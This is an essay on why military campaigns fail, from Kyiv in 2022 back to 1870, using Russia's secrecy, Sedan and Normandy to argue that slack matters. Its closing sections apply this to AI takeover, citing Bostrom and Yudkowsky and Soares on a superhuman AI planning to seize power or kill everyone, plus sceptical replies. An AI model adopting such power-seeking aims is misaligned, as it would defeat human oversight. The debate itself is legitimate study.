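Ukraine's president reportedly heard about the planned Russian landing at Hostomel more than five weeks before most of the Russian army knew there would be an invasion. American intelligence had discovered the plan, but Russia still achieved surprise because the Ukrainians did not believe the warning.

They had good evidence for their doubts. They listened to the Russian troops in Belarus, north of Kyiv, and found that the men did not expect a war and had not prepared for one. Ukrainian analysts also judged that there were too few troops there to take the city. They therefore concluded that the force was a diversion and that the real attack would come in Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014.

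Ukraine therefore kept more than ten brigades, about half its manoeuvre forces, in Donbas. It had one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades around Kyiv. It began to redeploy only about seven hours before the invasion, too late for many units to reach their positions.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues put the Russian advantage on the route from Belarus at 12 to 1. The ratio for the whole battle depends on which defenders are counted. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv* estimates that only 3,000 to 5,000 regular soldiers defended the city at first, which gives the Russians an advantage of 10 to 17 to 1. With territorial troops and volunteers, most of them poorly armed and disorganised, the defenders may have numbered 18,000, which would bring the ratio below 3 to 1.

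### Hostomel

Hostomel airport is about 12 miles from the centre of Kyiv and has a 3.5 km runway. On the morning of 24 February, about 34 helicopters left Belarus carrying 200 to 300 airborne troops. They flew low along the Dnipro, lost two helicopters near a dam, and reached the airport at about 11 a.m. Most of the Ukrainian brigade based there had gone east, leaving about 200 men, largely conscripts and rear-area soldiers.

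These men had taken up positions early that morning, and trucks blocked the runway. Two Russian transport helicopters still tried to land on it, apparently expecting no resistance. One of Areh's witnesses said the Russians had asked a captured comrade of his why the Ukrainians were shooting at them. The conscripts brought down several helicopters before they ran short of ammunition and withdrew. By about 1 p.m. the Russians held the airport.

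Their reinforcements never landed. Collins and colleagues report that about 1,000 soldiers in 18 transport planes turned back in mid-air, while the Modern War Institute gives up to 4,000 soldiers and 41 planes. It is still unclear whether the Russians turned back because they feared damage to the runway, the fighting around it or the loss of their aircraft. The Ukrainians counter-attacked around sunset and cratered the runway before leaving that night.

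The armoured column from Belarus had to drive 79 miles to Kyiv. It crossed the border at 4 a.m. and could have arrived by late afternoon at an average speed of less than seven miles an hour. It reached the airport the next day, between dawn and noon depending on the account, by which time the runway was useless.

Collins and colleagues found no evidence that the airborne units knew the plan early enough to rehearse it. The Modern War Institute thinks the attempt to seize Kyiv might have worked with more time to plan, full rehearsals and troops who could adapt to setbacks.

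### Columns on the same roads

The late orders caused just as much trouble for the units themselves. They crossed the border short of ammunition, fuel and food, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. They had no time to agree on routes, so many took the same roads, got mixed up and blocked the main junctions. They were ordered to drive in column and bypass any resistance, and many soldiers entered towns with their weapons unloaded.

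Russian radio operators had not had time to exchange encryption keys. Some soldiers took mobile phones from residents, and the Ukrainians listened to their calls. When units stopped to ask residents where they were, the residents reported them and Ukrainian artillery opened fire. In March, most radio traffic between Russian brigades and battalions was about where units were, and only 10 to 20 per cent was about directing the fighting.

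One decision about when to issue orders thus caused supply, communication and coordination failures across the whole force. It also made mission command impossible, because junior commanders received only a place and a time of arrival and could not improvise towards an aim that nobody had explained. Zabrodskyi and colleagues do not think that these commanders lacked initiative.

Historians of the campaign disagree about whether Russian logistics failed. CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists significant logistical problems among the main causes of Russia's failure. Collins and colleagues argue that there was no general logistical failure, and that the supply trouble near Kyiv came from Ukrainian ambushes, floods and broken bridges. Both explanations fit a plan that left little room for delay. Most units carried supplies for three to four days because they expected to have an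 open airport and a captured city by then, so the Ukrainians only had to delay them a little longer than that.

### Dispersal and resistance

Ukraine began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion and dispersed aircraft and air defences in the last hours. In the first 48 hours, the Russians attacked about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of its mobile ones. On the evening of 23 February, Ukrainian generals mined the sea off Odesa and moved units to better positions against the president's wishes, according to Hvylya's *If the invasion hadn't happened we'd have been court-martialled*, relaying an investigation by *The Guardian*.

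Much also went wrong on the Ukrainian side. The airport's managers had refused to let National Guard troops in to prepare defences. The battalion assigned to western Kyiv was still at its base, about 85 km south of the city, when the war began. One of its companies waited until midnight for its rifles because the truck carrying them had broken down. But Ukrainian soldiers had spent eight years preparing to fight the Russian army, so even units without orders knew what to do when a Russian column drove past.

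Civilians helped a great deal. The authorities handed out some 25,000 rifles in Kyiv. On the second day, a businessman who organised off-road races nearby persuaded the commander of the defence, Oleksandr Syrskyi, to blow up a dam where the river Irpin meets the Dnipro. The Irpin, which runs along the western side of Kyiv, had been 10 to 20 metres wide and became a lake more than 400 metres across in places. On 27 February the Ukrainians trapped a column on a narrow street in Bucha by hitting its first and last vehicles, and destroyed about fifty vehicles with artillery. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the two artillery brigades, more than the famous anti-tank missiles, with stopping the attack on Kyiv.

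The Russians came closest at Moshchun, a village on the Kyiv side of the Irpin. The Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine won the battle for Kyiv* reports that Ukraine's general staff considers the fighting there decisive. From 5 March the Russians crossed on pontoon bridges, which Ukrainian artillery kept destroying. By 18 March they had pushed the defenders to the edge of the village. But Syrskyi had ordered a larger breach in the dam, and the rising water made further crossings impractical. The Ukrainians retook Moshchun by 21 March. Russia announced its withdrawal in the last week of March, and its troops had left the Kyiv region by 6 April.

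### Why the plan did not change

Russian commanders could see by 27 February that the plan had gone seriously wrong, but they had no alternative. The plan included no points at which to stop and reconsider, and allowed for no outcome except success. Units ordered to bypass resistance kept trying to, even when this exposed their flanks. As late as 9 March, a tank column approached the eastern suburbs in close formation and drove into an ambush much like the one in Bucha. The confusion eased only towards the end of March, when senior officers came forward to find out where their units were.

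Other parts of the Russian military adapted much faster. The air force changed its tactics from 27 February. Its crews flew from bases in Russia, away from the confusion on the roads. The navy's written plan was to land marines near Odesa only once the army had advanced far enough along the coast. The army never got there, so the commanders called off the landing before committing the main force and avoided repeating a mistake.

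Russian leaders had also been receiving poor information since before the war. RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes the finding of Watling and his co-authors that the special services habitually exaggerated their successes and hid their weaknesses from superiors. The services had promised that their agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. Adam Elkus's New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes a chain of false reports from informants through spies and senior officers to President Vladimir Putin. Putin had planned largely in secret, and nobody around him had the power to contradict him.

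Putin did hear at least one warning. According to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army say experts* (2023), the head of the foreign intelligence service asked him for a delay because his people needed more time to prepare, but Putin refused. That warning was only about timing, and Putin may never have heard that the whole idea was wrong.

Secrecy made such errors harder to catch. Many officials helped with the preparations without knowing what the preparations were for. An officer who estimates how many men are needed to hold a road junction, for example, will give a lower number for an exercise than for a battle. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the Russians attacked along too many routes, with too few troops for many tasks, partly because specialists gave advice without knowing the whole plan. They also found no sign that an independent team had tested the plan.

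After the invasion began, the Russian military tended to assume that any strike it had ordered had succeeded. Its aircraft therefore flew early missions without jamming equipment, as if the Ukrainian air defences were gone. The Ukrainians soon learned to exploit this by photographing wrecked hangars, printing the pictures on sheets and stretching them over new shelters, so that the Russians would think the hangars were still in ruins.

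### What secrecy bought and what it cost

A simple formula shows why planners limit the number of people who know a secret. If each of n people independently has a chance q of giving it away, then:

chance that the secret holds = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, the secret has a 95 per cent chance of holding among 50 people, 61 per cent among 500 and less than 1 per cent among 5,000, so an army of 50,000 cannot keep it for long.

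But a leak does less harm the later it comes, because the enemy needs time to respond. Ukraine, for example, could not get all its units into position in seven hours. A planner can brief each group as late as its preparations allow. Drivers may need only a day's notice, while a staff assigning roads to 30,000 men needs much longer. If the Russians had briefed their staffs two or three days ahead, they would have risked some of their surprise but had time to assign routes and exchange encryption keys.

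Placing more fuel and ammunition near the border would also have carried a risk, because it might have convinced Ukraine that the threat to Kyiv was real. In the spring of 2021, Ukraine's partners had correctly dismissed an earlier Russian build-up, partly because it lacked the supporting units that an invasion needs.

But a fallback plan would have added almost no risk of a leak, since the same few officials could have written it. They could also have decided in advance what the columns should do if the airport was still closed after a day.

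### Could the plan have worked?

The plan assessed here is the one in the Russian orders of February 2022, which aimed to gain control of the Ukrainian state, with reaching Kyiv as a means to that end. It depended on surprise, an open runway within hours, columns that arrived on time, a government that fled or was captured, and a population that then gave in.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that with competent execution the plan "could have succeeded". They point to southern Ukraine, where the Russians took Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting and held territory without popular support, and to Mariupol, where the Russians expected fierce resistance and their commanders understood the aim. The army encircled Mariupol as planned and eventually took it. But the siege was long and destroyed the city, so Mariupol is weak evidence that well-prepared troops could have taken Kyiv in three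 days.

Watling and colleagues put more weight on the political premise. They argue that Russia expected Ukraine to disintegrate from within, and sent its columns as a military demonstration without seriously preparing for a long fight. The two views are closer than they look, since three of the four people who wrote the 2022 study also wrote the later one. The earlier study also says that the planners were wrong about Ukrainian society, but treats that mistake as less important than their failure to ask what would happen if they were wrong.

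Many others expected a quick Russian victory. Watling recalls in *Why didn’t Ukraine fall?* that a week before the invasion, the American government was certain that the Russians would strike at Kyiv and take it in 72 hours. Calling Russia's confidence in its army absurd would therefore be hindsight. But the planners also expected the Ukrainian army to hardly fight, and they could have known better. The war was already in its eighth year, and the Russians had killed more than 90 Ukrainian soldiers in 2021 alone. The planners also assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, though they could have known that short army contracts had left it with a large number of trained veterans.

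The counterfactual test is harder to apply here than in the earlier campaigns, because better execution would have changed what the enemy did. If the Russian troops had known their task a week earlier, the Ukrainians would probably have learned of it from the same radio traffic that had reassured them. They could then have moved brigades to Kyiv and blown up the bridges over the Irpin, nearly all of which were still standing on the first day.

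The Russians could still have made some improvements, such as using current maps, taking separate roads and preparing a fallback plan. With these, they might well have reached the centre of Kyiv in the first days. According to the Modern War Institute, losing the capital could have ended the war within weeks, though an insurgency might have followed. Controlling the country would still have depended on Ukrainians giving up, and even the conscripts at Hostomel had not done so.

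The plan was therefore unsound. It relied on a political collapse that the planners had little reason to expect, and left almost no margin for error if the collapse did not happen. The execution was also poor, but much of this resulted from the decision to keep the plan secret from the army.

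## Campaigns that succeeded despite bad execution

All the campaigns described so far failed. A list like this cannot show how often bad execution loses a campaign, because it leaves out the campaigns that armies carried out badly and won anyway. Suppose a historian graded the execution of 100 campaigns and got these invented results:

| | Won | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad execution | 40 | 40 | 80 |
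| Good execution | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Execution made no difference in this example, since half of the badly executed campaigns failed and so did half of the well-executed ones. Bad execution appears in 80 per cent of the 50 defeats only because it is common everywhere, as Clausewitz's account of friction would lead one to expect. Someone who studied only the defeats might mistake it for the usual cause. To measure its effect, a historian has to compare the share of defeats in the two rows, which requires data on the victories too.

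Real cases exist for all four combinations. Few campaigns are good or bad throughout, so some entries below grade only one important part.

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bad execution | Prussian supply in 1870; German traffic control in 1940; American parachute drops in Normandy in 1944 | British landing at Suvla in 1915; Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022 |
| Good execution | Israeli coordination in 1967 | Parachute drops on the first day of Market Garden |

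Victory also makes bad execution harder to see. *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988), a U.S. Army officer's thesis on the German breakthrough at Sedan, concludes that the victory was possible only because the officer corps was tremendously dedicated and had a culture of "efficiency mania". It also describes a complete breakdown of traffic discipline on the first day. If the Germans had lost, most accounts would probably give that breakdown first as the explanation.

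### Prussian supply in 1870

When war with France broke out in July 1870, the elder Moltke moved thirteen corps, nearly half a million men, to their assembly areas near the frontier in eleven days. His supply service could not keep up. According to HistoryNet, supplies reached the forward depots late and sat there, and wagons then had to catch up with the advancing armies. Only one German railway line ran into eastern France. Trains on it took two days to cover the first 18 miles, and one in seven turned back without reaching Nancy. Guns at French fortresses such as Toul and Metz covered other important lines. Livestock died in idle boxcars.

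Moltke had seen these problems in the war against Austria in 1866, when loaded freight cars backed up from the railheads because nobody had planned the unloading as carefully as the loading.

The Prussians succeeded despite neglecting supply because their army could fight for weeks with little help from its depots. The troops took food from the countryside. According to van Creveld's figures, they also fired less ammunition than they had brought with them, so late trains rarely left them short. The same neglect did the German army more harm in 1914, when it needed far more shells.

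The French were also making serious mistakes. They had the better railway network, four-fifths of it double-tracked, and it carried some 300,000 men to the front in three weeks with only two accidents. But many units were not ready for their trains, some of which left half empty. On arrival, whole regiments sat in their cars because no one had orders for them. France could not assemble enough troops in time for its planned invasion of Germany.

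French caution on the battlefield helped too. On 16 August a Prussian corps commander, Constantin von Alvensleben, attacked what he took for a French rearguard near Mars-la-Tour, west of Metz. It was the main French army, several times the size of his corps. Its commander, Marshal Bazaine, fell back on Metz instead of using his numbers to destroy the corps. The Prussians surrounded him there, and he surrendered in October.

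### The traffic jam in the Ardennes, 1940

In May 1940 Germany attacked in the Low Countries to draw the best Allied armies north, while its main armoured force drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Luxembourg and southern Belgium. This force was to cross the Meuse around Sedan, then head behind the Allied armies to the English Channel.

Panzer Group Kleist, which led the way, had 134,000 men, 41,000 motor vehicles and 1,250 tanks. On a single road it would have stretched for 1,540 km. The army gave it four roads, which left a column of 300 to 500 km on each. Each road had to take roughly 10,000 vehicles, half the number Horrocks later planned to send up his one road to Arnhem.

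The staff knew traffic was the main danger, because traffic control had gone badly in Poland. Rothbrust describes their precautions. Only messengers, ambulances and fire engines could drive east. Every vehicle in the group carried a white K, light aircraft watched the columns, and infantry divisions could cross the four roads only in very small groups, through gaps between the tanks.

The system broke down on 10 May, the first day. Infantry commanders who wanted a share of the victory took their columns onto the tank roads, sometimes with permission they should not have received. The military police officers in charge were too young and junior to stop them. At eleven that night, all three divisions of the leading corps, under Heinz Guderian, still had units strung out as far back as Germany. The corps behind it had reached none of its goals for the night. Kleist threatened a court martial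 and "the severest possible punishment", which could mean death, for anyone who used the roads without authority or pulled rank on the police.

Other things also went wrong. The Germans flew 400 men in tiny two-passenger aircraft to land behind the Belgian border defences. Rothbrust calls this a complete success because it disrupted Belgian communications. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser came to nearly the opposite view, that the landing made the Belgians fight harder where they were by cutting off their retreat, according to Nicholas Moran in *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a column on the website of the computer game World of Tanks. Frieser's version fits Rothbrust's own narrative better, since the Belgian company at Bodange could not disengage and held up a division's advance guard for five and a half hours. On the second day, German dive bombers attacked the town of Bouillon by mistake while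 German tanks were fighting for it.

Guderian had orders to secure the near bank of the Meuse on 11 May, but he reached it on the 12th and attacked across the river on the 13th. Even then, according to Miskimon, one regiment's artillery was stuck in traffic behind it, and its boats had arrived without the men to operate them.

Several things made up for all this. The air force attacked the French positions for hours in place of the missing guns. A few junior leaders got their men across and kept going. Moran, summarizing Frieser, credits the success at Sedan to three of them, a staff sergeant and two lieutenants. According to Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, the high command also gave the group three additional transport detachments carrying 4,800 tons of supplies, and Guderian's corps reached Calais with few serious interruptions.

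The French response helped the Germans most. French planners had expected a German force to need five to nine days just to get through the Ardennes, but the Germans reached the Meuse in 57 hours despite traffic jams. After an exercise in 1938, one French general had predicted 60 hours, but his superiors did not act on it. By March 1940 Allied intelligence had located seven panzer divisions opposite the sector between Sedan and Namur. Even so, Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, would not keep his Seventh Army in reserve, a decision HistoryNet calls mind-boggling. The division that held Sedan consisted mostly of reservists over thirty, who had spent more time pouring concrete than training.

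The French did not bomb the German columns while they stood on the forest roads because, according to Weapons and Warfare, they did not know about the jams. Once the Germans were over the river, the French counter-attacked too late. Units ordered at eight in the morning to attack at once might not start moving until six in the evening, shortly before dark.

### Luck or skill at Sedan

Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the English edition of a German official history from 1995, argues that both sides had sound campaign plans and that the German victory was not inevitable. If he is right about the French plan, then 1940 is also an example of a campaign lost through bad execution, because the French carried out their plan even worse than the Germans did. Execution in war is relative, so an army delayed by a day can still arrive first if its opponent is delayed by three.

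Frieser's account also gives luck a large role. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, a polemical essay, argues instead that the results were no accident, because the German army had deliberately trained its officers to seize opportunities and put radios in its tanks, and that a long chain of lucky events could not plausibly have favoured one side every time.

The point about training is good, but the same selection problem weakens the point about the chain of luck. People study the 1940 campaign because it was one of the most complete victories in modern history, and we should expect the most complete victories to involve both skill and an unusual run of luck. According to HistoryNet, most German staff officers had expected another war of attrition.

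Initiative also caused problems. Moran notes that Erwin Rommel, who led a panzer division further north, tended to be out of contact just when his superiors might have stopped him. Frieser believes that Rommel later exaggerated a British counter-attack at Arras to make himself look better. His report alarmed headquarters, which held back the tanks. This may have helped the British escape from Dunkirk.

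### The scattered drops in Normandy, 1944

Just after midnight on 6 June 1944, more than 13,000 American paratroopers flew to the Cotentin peninsula in Normandy, behind Utah Beach. One of the 101st Airborne Division's main tasks was to seize the inland ends of four causeways, which the 4th Infantry Division would need that morning to cross the flooded ground behind the beach.

Cloud broke up the aircraft formations, and anti-aircraft fire scattered them further. Ten of the 81 planes assigned to one of the 101st Airborne's drop zones found it, according to ibiblio's *The Airborne Assault*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history. The division lost about 60 per cent of the equipment it dropped. The 82nd Airborne did worse, and in one of its regiments only 4 per cent of the men landed in the right area. After 24 hours, the 101st controlled about 2,500 of its men and the 82nd about 2,000,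 roughly a third of those who had jumped, according to secretaryrofdefenserock.

The paratroopers nevertheless secured the causeways, mostly with the wrong units:

- **Exit 1.** The battalion assigned to it had landed miles away. A regimental commander and the division's commander, neither of whom knew where that battalion was, each sent a different unit instead. One of the two took the village at the end of the causeway around noon, and the other arrived to find the job done.
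- **Exit 2.** Part of the missing battalion fought its way south and got there at half past one, although its own headquarters had no idea it was coming.
- **Exit 3.** Lieutenant Colonel Robert Cole started with about thirty men from several units, picked up more on the way and reached the area with 75. They killed 50 to 75 Germans who were retreating from the beach and lost nobody.
- **Exit 4.** A patrol found it clear.

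Cole's men also checked a coastal battery that another battalion should have captured. Bombers had already wrecked it, and the Germans had left.

The men who took these places had no working chain of command above them, but they knew what the division was trying to do, and they did not have to hold out for long. Cole met troops from the beach at 1 p.m., six and a half hours after the seaborne landings began. At Arnhem, by contrast, Frost's men waited for tanks that had to drive 62 miles against a German army that recovered within hours.

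The Germans reacted slowly in Normandy, partly because the airborne landings were so scattered. By 1:30 a.m. the German Seventh Army had reports of landings from east of Caen to the Cotentin, and for several hours its commanders could not tell whether this was a major attack. History of War's *American Airborne Operations on D-Day, 6 June 1944* notes that the chiefs of staff of both senior German commanders in the west took the scattered landings as evidence of a feint. German troops near the 101st fired from their positions but were reluctant to leave them. At Foucarville, 87 Germans surrendered to a small group of paratroopers because they thought it was much larger. The American Battle Monuments Commission credits the success at Utah partly to this disruption.

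The confusion was a lucky side effect of a failure that came with heavy casualties. In *The Airborne Invasion of Normandy*, Crean puts American paratroop casualties on D-Day at 2,499 and says that 15 of the 16 battalion commanders in the 82nd's infantry regiments were killed or wounded. He writes that the 82nd and the 101st both accomplished their missions. The official history makes a slightly weaker claim, that the 101st accomplished most of its initial missions.

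The Allied drops in Sicily in July 1943 had gone even worse. Of 137 British gliders, 69 came down in the sea and 12 reached the target, but the invasion still succeeded. Market Garden failed even though its drops were the most accurate of the three operations. Accuracy mattered less in these operations than how soon help could arrive and what the enemy did in the meantime.

### Were the same features missing in the defeats?

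Four things helped the winners succeed despite their mistakes: slack, initiative by people on the spot, a slow or misinformed enemy, and superior resources. The table grades all nine campaigns on each. The grades are rough, and anyone assigning them already knows how the campaigns ended.

| Campaign | Slack | Initiative on the spot | Slow or misinformed enemy | Superior resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
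| Prussia, 1870 (won) | Food from the land, ammunition to spare | Yes | Yes | In men at the front |
| Sedan, 1940 (won) | Four roads, extra supplies, days in hand | Yes | Yes | In the air and at Sedan, not overall |
| Normandy drops, 1944 (won) | Several groups for each task, help within hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German offensive, 1914 (lost) | Little | Yes, but it opened a gap | No | No |
| Suvla, 1915 (lost) | About 48 hours | No | Yes | Ten to one on the first day |
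| Barbarossa, 1941 (lost) | Little | Yes | Only at first | No |
| Market Garden, 1944 (lost) | Little | In places | Only for a few hours | Yes, but too few transport aircraft |
| Iran rescue, 1980 (lost) | Two helicopters | Crews lacked information | Yes | Yes, but secrecy limited their use |
| Kyiv, 2022 (lost) | Almost none | No | Only at first | Locally |

Superior resources are a poor predictor of which badly executed campaigns succeeded. The British failed at Suvla despite having a larger advantage on the ground than any of the winners, while Germany won in 1940 with fewer tanks than the Allies and only about half as many guns.

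A commander's initiative is also a poor guide to whether a campaign succeeded. Kluck in 1914 and Guderian in 1940 both pushed ahead against their superiors' wishes and exposed a flank. In 1914 the French had intact railways and a new army at Paris to use against that flank, while in 1940 they reacted too slowly to exploit it. Kluck's decision looks rash and Guderian's looks brilliant mostly because the French responded differently.

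Slack, meaning spare time or resources, is the explanation that best fits these cases. All three successful campaigns had some, and most of the failed ones had little. The exception is Suvla, where the British had two days, a weak enemy and plenty of men, but wasted these advantages because nobody near the front understood that time mattered. Spare time is useless unless someone notices the failure and understands the aim well enough to respond. The Iran rescue force also had spare helicopters, but lost the use of one because its crew lacked a weather report.

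### Biddle's evidence on what wins battles

Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and no one seems to have graded design and execution separately in a large random sample of campaigns. The best-known systematic study of a related question, *Military Power* (2004) by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, compares how well numbers, technology and the way armies use their forces explain who wins battles.

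Biddle argues for the last of these. He describes a "modern system" of fighting that armies developed during the First World War to survive modern firepower. Attackers use cover, spread out, move in small independent groups and use supporting fire to suppress the enemy. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. Biddle tests the idea with statistics on twentieth-century wars and battles, a computer simulation of a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War, and three case studies. In the statistics, simple measures of material strength predicted the winner little better than chance. In one of the case studies, Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a deep defence.

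This supports the finding that resources alone do not rescue a badly executed attack, but it is weaker evidence about how often poor execution ruins a good plan. Biddle's "force employment" combines choices planners make beforehand, such as the depth of a defence, with the skill troops show in battle. The statistical datasets record numbers and results but not how well soldiers used terrain, so they test that skill only indirectly. His theory is also about conventional land battles, and a country can win most of those and still lose the war, as Germany did after 1941.

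### Plans that tolerate error

The three victories suggest a rough way to measure how much delay a plan can absorb:

margin in time = time the enemy needs to respond − time the plan needs

The French expected the Germans to take at least five days to get through the Ardennes. The Germans took 57 hours, so even with the traffic jams they were about two and a half days ahead of what the French expected. In Market Garden, Horrocks allowed more than three days to reach Arnhem, but Model had organised a defence by the first evening. Horrocks would therefore have arrived too late to forestall that defence even if he had kept to his schedule, and every lost hour made him later.

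A plan also tolerates error better if its parts can replace one another. At Utah Beach, any group of armed men could hold the end of a causeway. At Sedan, aircraft could do much of the work of artillery. Substitutes serve the same purpose as the retries in the Iran mission calculation. They work even when the first failure goes unreported, as long as several people are pursuing the same goal.

A planner partly controls how long his own plan takes, but he has to estimate how fast the enemy will respond. In 1940 the Germans had good evidence for their estimate. By late April their intelligence staff had identified 82 of a suspected 96 French and British divisions along the north-eastern front, and had worked out that the Allied reserves were spread too thinly to react quickly. When Halder's staff planned the invasion of the Soviet Union a year later, they again counted on the enemy being unable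 to recover in time, but they did not know how many divisions the Soviets had.

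## Which failures better planning could have prevented

Planners could have prevented some of the failures in the six defeats without great insight, because someone on their own side had already noticed the problem. Preventing others would have required more study, more trucks or a less ambitious goal.

The table sorts the main failures into four types. A failure is "known" if someone on the same side knew about the problem and the army had the means to deal with it. It is "knowable" if more checking would have revealed the problem. A "shortage" is a problem that only more resources or a smaller aim could have solved, even if the staff saw it coming. An "unforeseeable" event is one that no planner could have predicted or ruled out.

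| Failure | Campaign | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked Birdwood how he had found water | Suvla, 1915 | Known |
| Hamilton's staff did not tell Stopford how weak the Turkish positions were | Suvla, 1915 | Known |
| First and Second Armies had no firm common commander | German offensive, 1914 | Known |
| Hitler and Halder had not agreed on a main effort for the second half | Barbarossa, 1941 | Known |
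| The staff did not prepare properly for the autumn mud | Barbarossa, 1941 | Known |
| Montgomery relied on a raised road that tanks could not leave | Market Garden, 1944 | Known |
| Planners underrated how fast beaten German units regrouped | Market Garden, 1944 | Known |
| Radios had too short a range for the distances in the plan | Market Garden, 1944 | Known |
| Nobody warned the helicopter pilots about dust | Iran rescue, 1980 | Known |
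| A pilot turned back without a weather report that another crew had | Iran rescue, 1980 | Known |
| Headquarters never practised commanding without civilian telephones | German offensive, 1914 | Knowable |
| Moltke believed an exaggerated report of success | German offensive, 1914 | Knowable |
| Planners treated a guess about Soviet reserves as a fact | Barbarossa, 1941 | Knowable |
| The army neglected locomotive depots and unloading | Barbarossa, 1941 | Knowable |
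| Gavin and Lindquist understood the order for the Nijmegen bridge differently | Market Garden, 1944 | Knowable |
| A crew abandoned its helicopter over a warning that was probably false | Iran rescue, 1980 | Knowable |
| The task force never rehearsed the whole plan | Iran rescue, 1980 | Knowable |
| Planners expected Ukrainians to put up little resistance | Kyiv, 2022 | Knowable |
| The plan had no alternative if the airport stayed closed | Kyiv, 2022 | Knowable |
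| Most units got their orders too late to agree on routes | Kyiv, 2022 | Knowable |
| Kitchener refused Hamilton the corps commanders he wanted | Suvla, 1915 | Shortage |
| The army was too small to get round the French | German offensive, 1914 | Shortage |
| The horses needed more fodder than the transport could carry | German offensive, 1914 | Shortage |
| Trucks and trains could not support another major battle beyond Smolensk | Barbarossa, 1941 | Shortage |
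| The aircraft could carry only about half the troops at once | Market Garden, 1944 | Shortage |
| French troops attacked hard after ten days of defeat | German offensive, 1914 | Unforeseeable |
| Fog and cloud stopped flights on particular days | Market Garden, 1944 | Unforeseeable |
| A pump failed on one particular helicopter | Iran rescue, 1980 | Unforeseeable |
| Ukrainians flooded the Irpin valley | Kyiv, 2022 | Unforeseeable |

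Twenty of the 29 failures were known or knowable. The count is rough because another historian could split or merge some rows, or dispute the labels. For example, a Russian planner with a good map might have noticed the dam on the Irpin. The failures also differ greatly in importance.

Hindsight probably also inflates the number of failures that planners seem to have known about in advance. Historians search the files for warnings that came true and rarely record the ones that did not. Suppose a staff receives 50 warnings before a campaign and five of them are right. After a defeat, those five look like obvious signs that the staff ignored. But a staff that acted on all 50 would never attack. A better planner would need to tell the five correct warnings from the other 45.

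### The case for a much better planner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an AI seeking power would not adopt a plan so poor that people today could foresee how it would fail. The known failures in the table are of this kind, because people at the time foresaw them. Dutch staff officers could see what was wrong with the road to Arnhem, so a far more capable planner should have seen it too.

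*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not claim to know how, but they compare the situation to chess, where a beginner can safely predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves. On this view, the failures of human generals are poor evidence about an AI that would find options none of them considered.

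Such a planner would not have to foresee every accident, because slack protects against many failures that nobody can predict individually. Slack could have absorbed even some of the unforeseeable events in the table, such as the failed pump and the fog.

A better planner could also avoid defeats by declining attacks that are likely to fail. Suppose a commander has ten opportunities to attack, four with an 80 per cent chance of success and six with a 20 per cent chance. If he takes all ten, he can expect 4.4 victories and 5.6 defeats, but if he takes only the four good ones, he can expect 3.2 victories and 0.8 defeats. His success rate rises from 44 to 80 per cent without any improvement in how his troops fight.

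### The case that the limits lie elsewhere

The opposing view is that generals fail mostly because of conditions that a cleverer general would also face. The New Atlantis essay on AI and stupidity makes this case about one such condition, the behavior of other people. It points out that in stories of AI takeover, human greed and foolishness help the machine but never hinder it. In practice, people often outwit the systems meant to manage them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger surge pricing. Much of the data that an AI might use to study people is also fake, because advertisers pay for clicks and users, which gives others a reason to invent them. The essay concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

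Armies produce false data for similar reasons. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to manage the Vietnam War using statistics. The main measure of progress became the count of enemy dead, so units exaggerated it to please their superiors. Faster computers would not have corrected these figures. In a later survey, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure.

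Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect the same of persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve on such tasks.

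Jeffrey Heninger, a physicist who worked for the research group AI Impacts, explains one source of such limits with the game of pinball. A tiny error in the ball's position grows each time the ball bounces off a round bumper:

error after n bounces = initial error × kⁿ

Suppose the ball's position is measured to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and each bounce multiplies the error by five. After twelve bounces, the error is about 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, so the prediction is useless. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the weather is one of them. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because the missing information is too fine for anyone to measure.

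War also involves an opponent who adapts. The elder Moltke's remark about the first battle was partly about this, and Gallitelli draws the same point from Clausewitz.

### Prediction and correction

Comparing war with chess makes planning look easier than it is. Gallitelli cites Tolstoy's point in *War and Peace* that a chess player sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules, while chance, emotion and confusion disturb everything in war. But hidden information alone does not protect people from a better player. Poker programs have been beating leading professionals since 2017, even though the players hide their cards. The programs' advantage shows over many hands, however, and a general may get only one campaign.

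Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, lets it settle and aims again, rather than calculating twelve bounces ahead. A commander can do something similar if he gets honest reports and has time to act on them. Moltke's cycle of plan, battle and new plan worked this way, while Russia's 2022 plan had no points for stopping to reconsider. Because chaos affects both sides, it makes the result of any one campaign less certain but gives the defender no particular advantage.

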